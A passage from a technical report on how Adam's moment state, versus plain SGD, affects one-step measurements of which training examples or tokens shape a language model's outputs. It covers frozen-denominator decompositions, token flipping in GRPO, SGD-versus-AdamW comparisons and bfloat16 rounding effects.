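to the change in the output, where i runs over the parameters. Under SGD, the contribution is −η Σ fᵢ gₖᵢ. The factor 0.1 is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The division by √v̂ᵢ does, because it reduces the influence of parameters that usually have large gradients. With a fresh state, a similar weighting appeared only as an average over many masked batches, but with accumulated moments one masked update is enough.

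The earlier three-item example, with gradients A (10, 2, −0.2), B (1, −1, 0.3) and C (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), shows the difference. Now suppose that Adam has run for a long time, that the square roots of its second moments are (10, 2, 0.5), and that its first moments are (1, 0.2, 0.05). Removing each item in turn gives:

| Source of the change | SGD | Adam, fresh state | Adam, accumulated state |
|---|---|---|---|
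| A | −0.118 | −0.02 | −0.0016 |
| B | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.0002 |
| C | −0.011 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| Past batches | 0 | 0 | −0.0027 |
| Sum of the rows above | −0.132 | −0.04 | −0.0050 |
| Change from the full step | −0.132 | −0.03 | −0.0050 |

With the accumulated state, effects are additive again and the ranking is A, C, B, as under SGD. But A has only 8 times the effect of B, compared with 39 times under SGD, because A's largest gradient entry falls on a parameter that usually has large gradients. With other second moments, the ranking could also differ from SGD's.

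More than half of the change comes from past batches. Like weight decay, this part cancels out of a masked comparison but not a solo reading. A step on A alone changes the output by −0.0043 and a step on C alone by −0.0032, so C seems to have three quarters of A's effect when it has less than a third. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, defines an example's Adam direction as in a solo reading, by combining the moments from just before the step with that example's gradient alone. The directions of different examples therefore share the same momentum.

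To correct a solo reading, the researcher can subtract the effect of a step with zero gradient. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, PyTorch's optimisers still take a step when a gradient is zero but skip the parameter when the gradient is missing. If the researcher clears the gradients in the default way, they will be missing and the control step will do nothing.

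### Why experiments often start from a fresh state

Many people who download a model cannot use Adam's accumulated state because the developers did not publish it. Adam's moments take up about 8 bytes per parameter, which *Gefen* (2026), a proposal for a more compact optimiser, puts at roughly 97 GiB for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of how to save large models during training, reports that optimiser state makes up most of a checkpoint. Someone who only wants to run the model does not need it. The developers of the *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, a set of models for research on filtering training data, published the optimiser states in a separate release and direct most users to a different version. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without its AdamW moments as a common workflow.

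Common software also starts with a fresh optimiser state by default. A new Adam optimiser in PyTorch has both moments at zero, and a researcher must load any saved moments explicitly. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a popular training tool, creates a new AdamW optimiser unless the user supplies one. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, it restores the old state when it resumes from a full checkpoint, but starts the optimiser from scratch if the optimiser files are missing. These defaults make a fresh state likely when a paper does not mention the moments, though they don't show how many published one-step experiments used one.

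A fresh state matters less if training continues for many steps. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) is a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The researchers combined weights from two training runs, a recipient and a donor, and then continued training with fresh moments, the recipient's moments or the donor's moments. Across 20 pairs of runs, the main distinction between slow and fast recipients held in all three conditions, and the moments had only a secondary effect. This result does not carry over to one-step experiments, because Adam had time to build up new moments here and a single step is too short for that.

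Even in longer training, resetting the optimiser can disrupt the first steps that follow. *LLMTailor* (2026), a tool for saving parts of a model, warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without the optimiser state. The unusually large first step is a plausible cause. In the runs that restarted AdamW in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, the learning rate rose gradually over 250 steps, which limits the disruption.

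A researcher who has the weights and some of the training data, but not the moments, could rebuild an approximate state by running Adam on many batches with the learning rate set to zero, so that the moments accumulate while the weights stay fixed. After 100 batches, the next gradient has only about 1% of the weight in the second moment. The rebuilt state would avoid the sign-like first step, though it would not match the original moments exactly, because those came from gradients at earlier weights.

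Three mistakes can spoil an accumulated state:

- The researcher restores the weights between two solo updates but keeps using the same optimiser. If the optimiser started fresh, the first item then supplies 47% of the weight in the second item's first moment.
- The researcher loads saved moments into a model that lists its parameters in a different order. PyTorch matches moments to parameters by position and does not verify the match.
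- The researcher edits the weights but keeps the old moments. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* deals with edits that leave the model's outputs unchanged but alter its gradients. To match, the first moment has to change by the same factor as the gradient, and the second moment by the square of that factor.

Even with this correction, the edited models in that study did not train exactly like the originals. Their perplexity was 0.058 ± 0.017 higher than the unedited model's 23.91. This small gap shows that Adam's response depends on how a network represents a function, as well as on the function itself.

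### The frozen denominator

Researchers can also divide up an Adam step without removing anything. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to do this while studying why language models learn features that do not help to predict the next token. For a given position in the text, they split the training gradient into three components:

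- The direct component comes from predicting the next token, and passes through the model's internal representation at that position.
- The pre-cached component comes from predicting later tokens, and passes through the same representation.
- The shared component does not pass through that representation at all, but can still change it, because the model uses the same parameters at every position.

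The three components add up to the full gradient, so under SGD they also divide the step. Under Adam, three separate updates would not add up to the real one. Rofin and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate first moment for each component, with the usual β₁, and a single second moment for the full gradient. The update is then

θₜ − θₜ₋₁ = −η (m̂_direct + m̂_pre-cached + m̂_shared) / (√v̂ + ε)

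This equation is exact because the first moment is linear in the gradients, so the three first moments add up to Adam's own, and all three are divided by the same denominator. That denominator is the one Adam used at that step, including the effect of the current gradient. Ding and colleagues fix the denominator at its value from the previous step, which makes their version an approximation.

To measure a component's influence on a feature, Rofin and colleagues calculate how far the component's part of each step moves the feature towards its form in the finished model, then add up the results. This takes two training runs, because the finished features aren't known until training ends. After the first run, they train linear probes, simple models that read a feature from the network's internal activations. They then retrain the network with the same random seed and data order, measuring each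 component's influence as it trains. Saving every gradient component in the first run would have avoided the second, but would have needed far too much disk space.

In one experiment, Rofin and colleagues used a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models represent the state of the board internally. The researchers call a square useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves, and useless if it would not. The direct component had a positive influence on the representation of useful squares, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.85 to 12.38. For useless squares the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. The model still learned the useless squares, mainly through the shared component, whose interval for them was 2.93 to 9.91.

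This supports their explanation of why the model represents useful squares more accurately. However, they measured 16 of the 64 squares and trained only one Othello model for this analysis, so the intervals do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

They also trained small language models on children's stories, with ten random seeds. For grammatical features such as parts of speech, direct influence was clearly larger than pre-cached influence in every layer. The reverse was true in the two middle layers for a feature that recorded a token's position in the original story.

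### Dividing a step and removing a component

Holding the denominator fixed splits the step Adam took into a contribution from each component. These contributions don't give the step Adam would have taken without one of the components, because every component also affected the denominator.

Credits and removal effects differ most at a fresh first step. In the three-item example, freezing the denominator gives A a credit of −0.012 and B and C −0.009 each, which add up to the full change of −0.03. But removing C has no effect, and removing A or B changes the output by −0.02. With the accumulated state, the two agree to within 1%, because one batch hardly changes the denominator.

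This agreement no longer holds when a component is removed from the whole of training. Suppose a parameter receives gradients from two unrelated sources, with typical sizes of 3 and 4. Their squares add up to 25, so Adam divides by about 5. If the larger source had been absent from the start, Adam would have divided by about 3, and the smaller source would have moved the parameter 67% further at each step. Keeping the denominator frozen misses this change. Deng and colleagues describe the same problem for single examples under AdamW, where shifting the parameters by an example's contribution is no longer equivalent to removing the example. Their method for AdamW therefore changes the gradient and follows the effect through both moments.

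A researcher has to train without a component to find out what happens without it. Rofin and colleagues did this for the pre-cached component by blocking gradients between positions. The loss of the small language models rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes still recovered grammatical features about as well as before. Retraining and the frozen denominator lead to the same conclusion about grammar here, which is good evidence that pre-caching contributes little to it.

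Momentum also complicates single-step measurements. At the default β₁, the current batch has only a tenth of the weight in the first moment, and the latest seven batches together have about half. Each component in Rofin and colleagues' method therefore consists mostly of gradients from earlier batches. This suits their purpose because they sum influence over all of training, which includes the later steps where the delayed part of each gradient's effect appears. In a one-step experiment, the researcher has to separate the current batch from the history, for example by giving the old momentum its own component. A one-step measurement also misses most of the batch's eventual effect. If the denominator stays the same, a batch makes 10% of its total contribution to the updates in the first step and about 65% within ten steps.

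## A controlled one-step experiment: removing tokens from a reinforcement-learning update

Cheng and colleagues give the most direct argument for using SGD in one-step measurements. They noticed that reinforcement learning often moves a token's probability in the opposite direction to its reward, explained this with the first-order formula, and tested the explanation by removing tokens from an update. They ran the test with SGD, although the training they wanted to explain probably used AdamW. The test is good evidence that tokens affect each other through their gradients, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in real training comes from the optimiser.

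### Token flipping

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model's answers to one maths problem, called rollouts, form a group. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six out of eight answers are right, for example, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

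GRPO weights every token in an answer by that answer's advantage, so a decisive step in the reasoning gets the same weight as a comma. Unlike GRPO, some methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer is going at each point, which lets them give tokens different weights.

After an update, nearly half of the tokens moved in the unexpected direction, becoming less likely in right answers or more likely in wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. The shares of tokens whose probability rose, fell or stayed the same, and the sizes of the changes, were very similar in right and wrong answers. They found the same pattern in three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. It largely disappeared when they trained on right answers only, so they concluded that flipping comes from interactions between right and wrong answers.

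These shares ignore the size of each change. A token's probability can hardly change if the model already predicts it with near certainty, but that token counts as much as one whose probability doubles. Weighting the flipping rate by the size of each change would show more clearly how much of the learning goes against the reward.

### Which tokens affect each other

Under SGD, a token's own term in the first-order formula always has the same sign as its advantage. A small SGD step can therefore move a token's probability against its advantage only through coupling with other tokens in the batch. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* had already used a similar decomposition of a GRPO step into inner products between tokens, also assuming plain gradient descent.

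The question in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) was which groups of tokens help or hinder the model's confidence in right answers.

The coupling between tokens j and k depends on the inner product of their gradients, Kⱼₖ = gⱼ · gₖ, which Cheng and colleagues call the coupling kernel. Computing it for every pair would be very expensive because each gradient has billions of entries, so they use only the gradient of the model's last layer. There, a token's gradient is the product of h, the summary of the text so far, and an error vector r, which holds 1 − p for the token itself and minus the predicted probability for every other word. The kernel then splits into two factors:

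Kⱼₖ ≈ (hⱼ · hₖ) × (rⱼ · rₖ)

The first factor is large when the two contexts are similar. The second depends on whether the two tokens are the same word:

- For the same word, it is about (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ). This is 0.81 if the model gave both tokens a probability of 10%, but only 0.01 if it gave both 90%.
- For different words, it is the overlap between the two predicted distributions, minus the probability that each position gave to the other's word. These numbers are usually all small.

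The formula therefore predicts that strong coupling occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model predicted with low confidence. Measurements on sampled token pairs fit this prediction.

The formula for identical words leaves out the overlap between the probabilities that the two positions give to the other words. This overlap is between 0 and (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), so the exact value is between one and two times the formula's value, and the prediction still holds.

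Different words can also couple strongly if both are likely at the same positions. Suppose the model gives "so" and "thus" probability 0.5 each at two positions, and writes "so" at one and "thus" at the other. The second factor is then 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so making one word more likely makes the other less likely. Such pairs seem uncommon, since the large values in the sample came mainly from identical words.

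Coupling can easily reverse the direction in which a token's probability moves. In the group with six right answers, suppose that "therefore" occurs once in a right answer and once in a wrong one, with nearly the same gradient both times. The right answer pushes the word's probability up with weight 0.58 and the wrong answer pushes it down with weight 1.73, so the word becomes less likely in both answers.

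If the word occurs equally often in all eight answers, the pushes cancel and its probability hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues propose a "cancellation hypothesis", in which GRPO works without a critic because the pushes cancel for words shared by right and wrong answers but remain for words more specific to right answers. In support, they compared two updates from the same saved model. An update on right answers alone mainly boosted formatting and template tokens, while the full update shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

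The optimiser matters for this hypothesis because cancellation makes some gradients small. For example, if shared words push one parameter by 10 in right answers and by −9.9 in wrong ones, the net push is 0.1. A second parameter might get a push of 1 from a word that occurs only in right answers. SGD moves the second parameter ten times as far as the first, but a fresh Adam step moves both equally far. Once Adam has accumulated moments, the step also depends on past gradients. If the first parameter's gradients nearly always cancel, its second moment is small, and Adam enlarges the remaining push.

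### The masked-update test

To test the formula, Cheng and colleagues chose candidate tokens and, for each one, a set of other tokens to remove from the loss. They subtracted the candidate's log-probability after the masked step from its log-probability after the full step. A positive difference means the removed tokens would have made the candidate more likely. The Boost Rate is the share of candidates with a positive difference, and the Mean Boost is the average difference.

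The experiment used SGD without momentum at a learning rate of 0.1. This choice follows work by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Do We Need Adam?*, 2026), who successfully trained language models with SGD in reinforcement learning and found that it needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW. Adam's sign-like first step would have hidden differences in gradient size between tokens, which are large in GRPO. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens* (2025) reports that low-probability tokens produce disproportionately large gradients. These tokens should couple most strongly.

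Cheng and colleagues ran the test twice, updating only the last layer and then all parameters:

| Removed tokens | Boost Rate, last layer | Mean Boost, last layer | Boost Rate, all parameters | Mean Boost, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6% | −0.0039 | 50.2% | +0.0048 |
| Same word only | 66.2% | +0.0224 | 66.4% | +0.0241 |
| Low confidence only | 44.2% | −0.0004 | 43.0% | −0.0012 |
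| Same word and low confidence | 74.1% | +0.0301 | 75.0% | +0.0306 |

The paper's discussion of the two middle rows states only that relaxing either condition weakens the effect. The order of the table's columns and the formula both indicate that the 66% belongs to identical words and the 44% to low confidence. A rate slightly below half is plausible for different words, because they sometimes compete for the same place.

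A Mean Boost of 0.0306 means that the removed tokens would have raised the candidate's probability by about 3%. This is roughly six times the largest average for random tokens. The random-token averages give some idea of the noise, but the table has no confidence intervals. The Boost Rate also rises with the predicted coupling, and removing more of the strongly coupled tokens increases both the Boost Rate and the Mean Boost. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance.

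A removed token's effect depends on its advantage as well as its coupling, so the 75% does not measure the formula's accuracy. An identical token from a wrong answer, for example, should push the candidate down. The test's description does not specify whether the removed tokens came from right answers, wrong answers or both. If they came from both, even a perfect formula would give a Boost Rate below 100%. A better score would be the share of candidates that moved in the direction the formula predicts with advantages included.

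The average results over many tokens are almost the same for the last layer and for all parameters, but the last layer predicts changes in individual tokens much less well. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues updated either the whole model or only the last layer on the same answers. About 70% of tokens moved in the same direction under both updates, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. If the two sets of changes were jointly Gaussian, this would correspond to a correlation of 0.59, and the last layer would explain about a third of the variance in the changes from the whole-model update.

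### Which optimiser produced the flipping?

Cheng and colleagues report the masked test only with SGD. They do not name the optimiser for the flipping measurements or for the comparison with right answers alone, and their pseudocode for both contains only a generic GRPO update.

The optimiser was very probably AdamW. They trained their models with verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is the default in verl's *Config Explanation*. According to EduardDurech (2025), in *[BREAKING][misc] feat*, a proposed change to the library's code, the default optimiser is PyTorch's AdamW. SGD is an unlikely choice at this learning rate, which is 100,000 times smaller than the one in the masked test. Since they measured flipping during training, AdamW's moments had probably accumulated over earlier steps.

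If so, momentum could cause much of the flipping. Nine tenths of Adam's first moment comes from earlier batches, which contain different problems. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the cosine between the current gradient and the accumulated momentum was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, but −0.007 in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, then, the earlier batches push the model in a direction almost unrelated to the current batch's gradient.

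By a rough calculation, this could make about 35% of tokens move the wrong way, even if the current batch's part of the first moment would move every token in the direction of its advantage. If successive gradients are unrelated and have similar lengths, the part of the first moment from earlier batches is about twice as long as the part from the current batch. The 35% figure assumes that the earlier batches' push on the tokens is also typically twice as large, that it is unrelated to the current batch's push, and that both pushes are Gaussian.

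This calculation ignores Adam's denominator and any words the batches have in common. Each batch of 1,024 answers in these training runs supplied four optimiser steps, and the share would also be smaller if a measured update covered several steps. The calculation still shows that flipping in an AdamW step is not by itself evidence of coupling within the batch.

The drop in flipping when training on right answers alone does not rule out momentum either. The earlier batches in such a run also contain only right answers, so momentum tends to boost the wording that right answers share.

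Rounding is another possible cause. Verl's example settings generate answers in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and come with a recommendation to use the same format in training. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, a range where the score of a likely word can easily fall. If the measurements used this format for the scores, rounding could reverse the direction of many small changes.

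There is also evidence that the flips are not all noise. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much a token helps by having the model finish an answer 256 times from just before the token and 256 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model reached the right result. Tokens that the update boosted helped more on average than tokens it suppressed, in both right and wrong answers.

The difference was only a few thousandths in the experiments with different batch sizes, so a large part of it could still be random. It grew with batch size and with repeated updates on the same batch. Momentum could explain part of the growth with repetition, because each repetition gives the current batch more weight in the first moment.

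Full training runs provide some further support. Keeping all the answers to a problem in the same optimiser step, and balancing right and wrong answers, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 37.8 to 45.0. The two smaller models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's training had collapsed without these changes, so some of its gain may come from greater stability. Batch composition matters in real training, but these scores cannot separate the effects of coupling and Adam's rescaling.

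The comparison with right answers alone also depends on whether reloading the saved model restores the optimiser's moments. According to the pseudocode, the experiment takes the step on right answers first, reloads the saved model, and then takes the full step. Verl saves and loads the moments by default, and with that default both steps start from the same state. If the code reloaded only the model's parameters, the gradient from the first step would still have a weight of 9% in the first moment during the full step, almost as much as the full batch's 10%. That would make the two updates look more alike than they should, so it would not explain the clear difference between them.

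### The missing comparison

A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the masked test from one checkpoint, with the same answers and the same removed tokens, under four updates:

| Update | Settings | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Learning rate 0.1, no momentum | Repeats the existing test |
| Fresh Adam | Both moments at zero, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Removed tokens matter mainly where they change a gradient's sign |
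| Adam with accumulated state | Both moments from the checkpoint | Nearly additive, with a different weight for each parameter |
| Adam with large epsilon | Both moments at zero, ε = 1, learning rate 0.1 | Almost the same as SGD |

The last update checks the software. For gradients below 0.01, its step should match SGD's to within 1%. If the two give different results, the cause must be something other than the denominator. Weight decay is a likely cause. At this learning rate, AdamW's usual setting of 0.01 would shrink every weight by 0.1% in one step, so the researcher should turn weight decay off. The researcher could then lower ε in stages from 1 to 10⁻⁸, adjusting the learning rate to match, to find where the coupling pattern starts to weaken.

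The first step of a freshly initialised Adam may be less sign-like in reinforcement learning than Cheng and colleagues assume. Mukherjee and colleagues found that after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the square root of the second moment had a standard deviation of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ across parameters, only 23 times the default epsilon. A parameter with a gradient of that size moves 96% of a full first step, but one with a gradient a tenth as large moves only 70%. The standard deviation doesn't show how large a typical gradient is, so the researcher should measure the gradients directly before treating the first step as sign descent.

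In the masked test under SGD, adding low confidence to the same-word condition raises the Boost Rate from 66% to 75%, because less confident tokens have larger gradients. Gradient size matters less in Adam's first step, so this gap should shrink there. It should mostly return when Adam has accumulated moments.

A fair comparison needs several controls:

- The researcher reloads both the weights and the moments before every step, and divides the loss by the same number of tokens in full and masked steps.
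- Gradient clipping, which verl applies at a length of 1 by default, stays off because it would distort the SGD steps.
- The weights and the calculations use 32-bit numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that rounding can erase small updates altogether.
- The learning rates make the typical change in log-probability equal across the four updates. Otherwise the Mean Boosts are not comparable.

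The researcher should also record how many tokens flip in each full step, because the masked test alone cannot explain the flipping. The old momentum cancels out of a masked comparison but still affects which tokens flip. An extra run with the first moment set to zero and the second moment taken from the checkpoint would remove that momentum. The flipping rate under SGD would measure the effect of coupling without any rescaling. The change in that rate from SGD to the extra run would measure what Adam's denominator adds, and the further change from the extra run to the ordinary accumulated state would measure what momentum adds.

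## Full training runs: does an SGD step represent real training?

A one-step SGD measurement is more informative about real training if SGD can also train the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD can train models in reinforcement learning, and the masked-token experiment adopted their SGD setting. The evidence that SGD works for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is weaker. Even in reinforcement learning, SGD and AdamW change the parameters in very different ways.

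### Four optimisers in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues used GRPO to train three language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They compared AdamW with SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. For the other two, they tried several rates and reported the best. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with answers limited to either about 3,000 tokens, the limit used in training, or about 8,000.

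| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD beats AdamW in five of the six rows, but mostly by very little. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one question on either changes the average by 0.56 points, and three of SGD's five leads are smaller than that. The results support SGD being about as good as AdamW here, but not better.

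The other experiments mostly agree. On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt solve rate was 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD. In a longer, 500-step run on generated puzzles that became harder as the model improved, SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the two as comparable under PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a critic, although the smaller model scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW on one benchmark.

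### Two diagnostics of Adam's state

To explain why SGD works here, Mukherjee and colleagues compared Adam's moments at step 50 of reinforcement learning and step 50 of supervised fine-tuning, both on Qwen3-1.7B.

They first measured how much √v, the square root of Adam's second moment, varies across parameters. Its standard deviation was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning. If √v were the same for every parameter, Adam would divide every contribution by the same number, and a masked update with accumulated moments would rank items exactly as SGD does. A small spread therefore seems to support using SGD as a stand-in for Adam.

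However, the standard deviation also depends on the overall size of the gradients. If every gradient in reinforcement learning were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, but Adam would still weight the parameters just as unequally. The ratio between parameters is more relevant, and Mukherjee and colleagues report it indirectly through AdamW's effective learning rate for each parameter, η/(√v + ε). In one reinforcement learning run, these rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10. So Adam's weights differed by up to a factor of ten even among typical parameters, while SGD weights them all equally. Judging by the benchmark scores, this difference seems to matter little for learning the task, but it could still change which examples receive credit.

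The second diagnostic, the cosine between gradient and momentum, is 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but close to zero in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the low value as a sign that momentum is less useful in reinforcement learning. For a one-step experiment, though, it also means that SGD approximates the AdamW step less well. If successive gradients are unrelated and have similar lengths, the cosine between the current gradient and Adam's full first moment is only about 0.44. In supervised fine-tuning, the two would point in almost the same direction. Even in reinforcement learning, SGD can represent a batch's total contribution, which momentum spreads over later steps.

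The cosine of 0.997 also needs checking, because gradients from different batches are rarely so closely aligned. Roulet and Agarwala's figures for a small language model, for example, would give a cosine of about 0.7. Mukherjee and colleagues measured only one step of one run.

Past gradients can be useful even when the cosine is low. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9 is too small for its benefit to stand out from the noise. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with AdamW. After 150 steps, its accuracy was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with β₁ = 0.9, and 46.1% with β₁ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, which gives all past gradients nearly equal weight. The gain suggests that many batches share a weak common direction, even if each batch's gradient looks unrelated to the previous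 ones. An SGD step on one batch may therefore be a noisy estimate of the run's overall direction, and researchers interested in the run should average over many batches.

### Why the argument is weaker for pretraining and fine-tuning

SGD usually trains transformers poorly when they learn to predict given text, as in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model on web text. Even after tuning, SGD with momentum ended with a loss more than 60% higher than Adam's. SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5, while Adam's effective rates were 100 to 10,000 times larger than SGD's. Adam's steps were about 100 times longer, so SGD stayed much closer to the starting point.

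Glentis and colleagues traced the divergence to sudden spikes in gradient size and to output-layer gradients that varied widely between words. Clipping these large gradients let them train a 7-billion-parameter model with SGD at a learning rate of 300. Its loss was about 2.3% higher than Adam's, compared with more than 50% higher without these changes.

This makes SGD a more plausible stand-in for pretraining, but the version that trains well uses gradient clipping, while the one-step measurement uses plain SGD. Clipping multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the whole batch, so removing one item can change the size of the others' contributions. With plain SGD the contributions simply add up, but the model trains much less well.

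In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared SGD and Adam on text, images, genomes and graphs, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both. Larger batches consistently shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam. For a language model with 50 million parameters and a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. Good results with SGD at a small batch size are therefore weak support for using it to represent large-batch pretraining.

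An SGD step still measures how an item's gradient directly changes a pretrained model's outputs, but researchers have less reason to assume that AdamW training produced the same changes in the same proportions.

### Similar scores, different updates

In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, SGD changed only about 0.02% to 0.46% of the parameters over a whole training run. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on maths, SGD changed 0.06% of the parameters, with or without momentum, while AdamW changed 8.9% and RMSProp 13.6%. SGD's changes were spread across layers, but within each weight matrix they spanned fewer directions than AdamW's.

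Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that SGD changes fewer parameters because it lacks a separate learning rate for each one. Adam enlarges the updates of parameters with small gradients, which rounding would otherwise erase. The comparison fits this explanation: RMSProp and AdamW both rescale the updates and change many parameters, while adding momentum to SGD makes no difference.

"Changed" here means changed by more than 0.00001. At SGD's learning rate of 0.1, a parameter passes this threshold only if its gradients over the run add up to more than 0.0001. Over 270 steps, that takes a gradient of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step, always in the same direction. When gradients from different batches are nearly unrelated, they mostly cancel, so few parameters pass the threshold. Many of the parameters below it may still have moved slightly.

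Other work also suggests that such counts depend heavily on how researchers store and compare the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that reinforcement learning updates as little as 5% of a model's parameters and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation because a fixed threshold is unreliable for weights stored in bfloat16, where the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the weight. For weights below about 0.002, these gaps are smaller than 0.00001, so a threshold of that size can miss a real change.

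With a better test, Zhu and colleagues still found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. But when they raised the learning rate, most of this sparsity disappeared. They conclude that rounding hid many small updates, though rounding alone does not explain why different training runs changed many of the same weights.

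*SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a study of how to transfer updated weights between machines, compares the formats more directly. In a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion parameters, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an optimiser step. Most of the weights that changed still rounded to the same bfloat16 value as before.

The sparsity result shows that the two optimisers distribute their changes differently, but it is not evidence that SGD leaves nearly all parameters untouched. Two runs can reach the same benchmark score through different parameters, so we can't tell from the scores whether an example mattered as much in one run as in the other.

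### Choosing the size of the step

SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW because gradients in these models are tiny and SGD does not divide by their size. In a sweep on Qwen3-8B, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD worked about equally well at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, learned less at 0.01, and that training collapsed at 10.

AdamW's effective rates help explain this range. Most were between 1 and 10, but the formula for them omits bias correction, which multiplies √v by about 4.5 at step 50. With the correction, most would lie between about 0.2 and 2, close to the range where SGD worked best.

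To compare the optimisers in a one-step experiment, a researcher can match the lengths of their steps. The SGD learning rate is then

η_SGD = |Δθ_Adam| / |G|

where Δθ_Adam is the Adam step and G is the batch gradient. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a fresh Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ has a length of about 0.041. If the batch gradient has length 0.5, the matching SGD rate is 0.08. There is a precedent for this in training: according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), users of the newer optimiser Muon rescale its updates to the root-mean-square size of AdamW's.

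Steps of equal length can still change the output by different amounts. In the earlier three-parameter example, a fresh Adam step changes the output about 1.5 times as much as an SGD step of the same length, because it is better aligned with the output's gradient. If the question is about outputs, the researcher should instead match the typical change in log-probability. This involves taking a trial step with each optimiser, measuring the median absolute change over a fixed set of tokens, and adjusting the learning rates until the medians agree. These tokens should be separate from the ones under study, or the adjustment could remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

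Whichever match the researcher chooses, the SGD step must be small enough for the output to respond linearly. Halving the learning rate should halve the change. Suppose a token's log-probability rises by 0.030 at the full rate and 0.016 at half the rate. If the deviation comes from a second-order term, the first-order effect at the full rate is

4 × 0.016 − 0.030 = 0.034

The full-rate reading is therefore about 12% too low. Another option is to take one step forwards and one backwards from the same saved model, then halve the difference between the two outputs. This cancels the second-order term. If the readings remain far from linear, the learning rate is too large for the first-order formula, even if it works well for training.

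### Rounding can erase a small step

A learning rate can also be too small to change a weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports median weight sizes between about 0.010 and 0.018 in five language models, so a weight of 0.02 is typical. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. If a weight starts on one of these values, any change smaller than half that gap, about 0.00006, rounds back to where it started.

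An AdamW update of 10⁻⁶ is about 60 times too small to change the stored weight. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient would have to exceed 0.0006 to change it, which is more than a hundred times the typical size in the reinforcement learning runs above. In 32-bit precision, neighbouring values near 0.02 are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a change of 10⁻⁶ is stored with an error of at most 0.1%.

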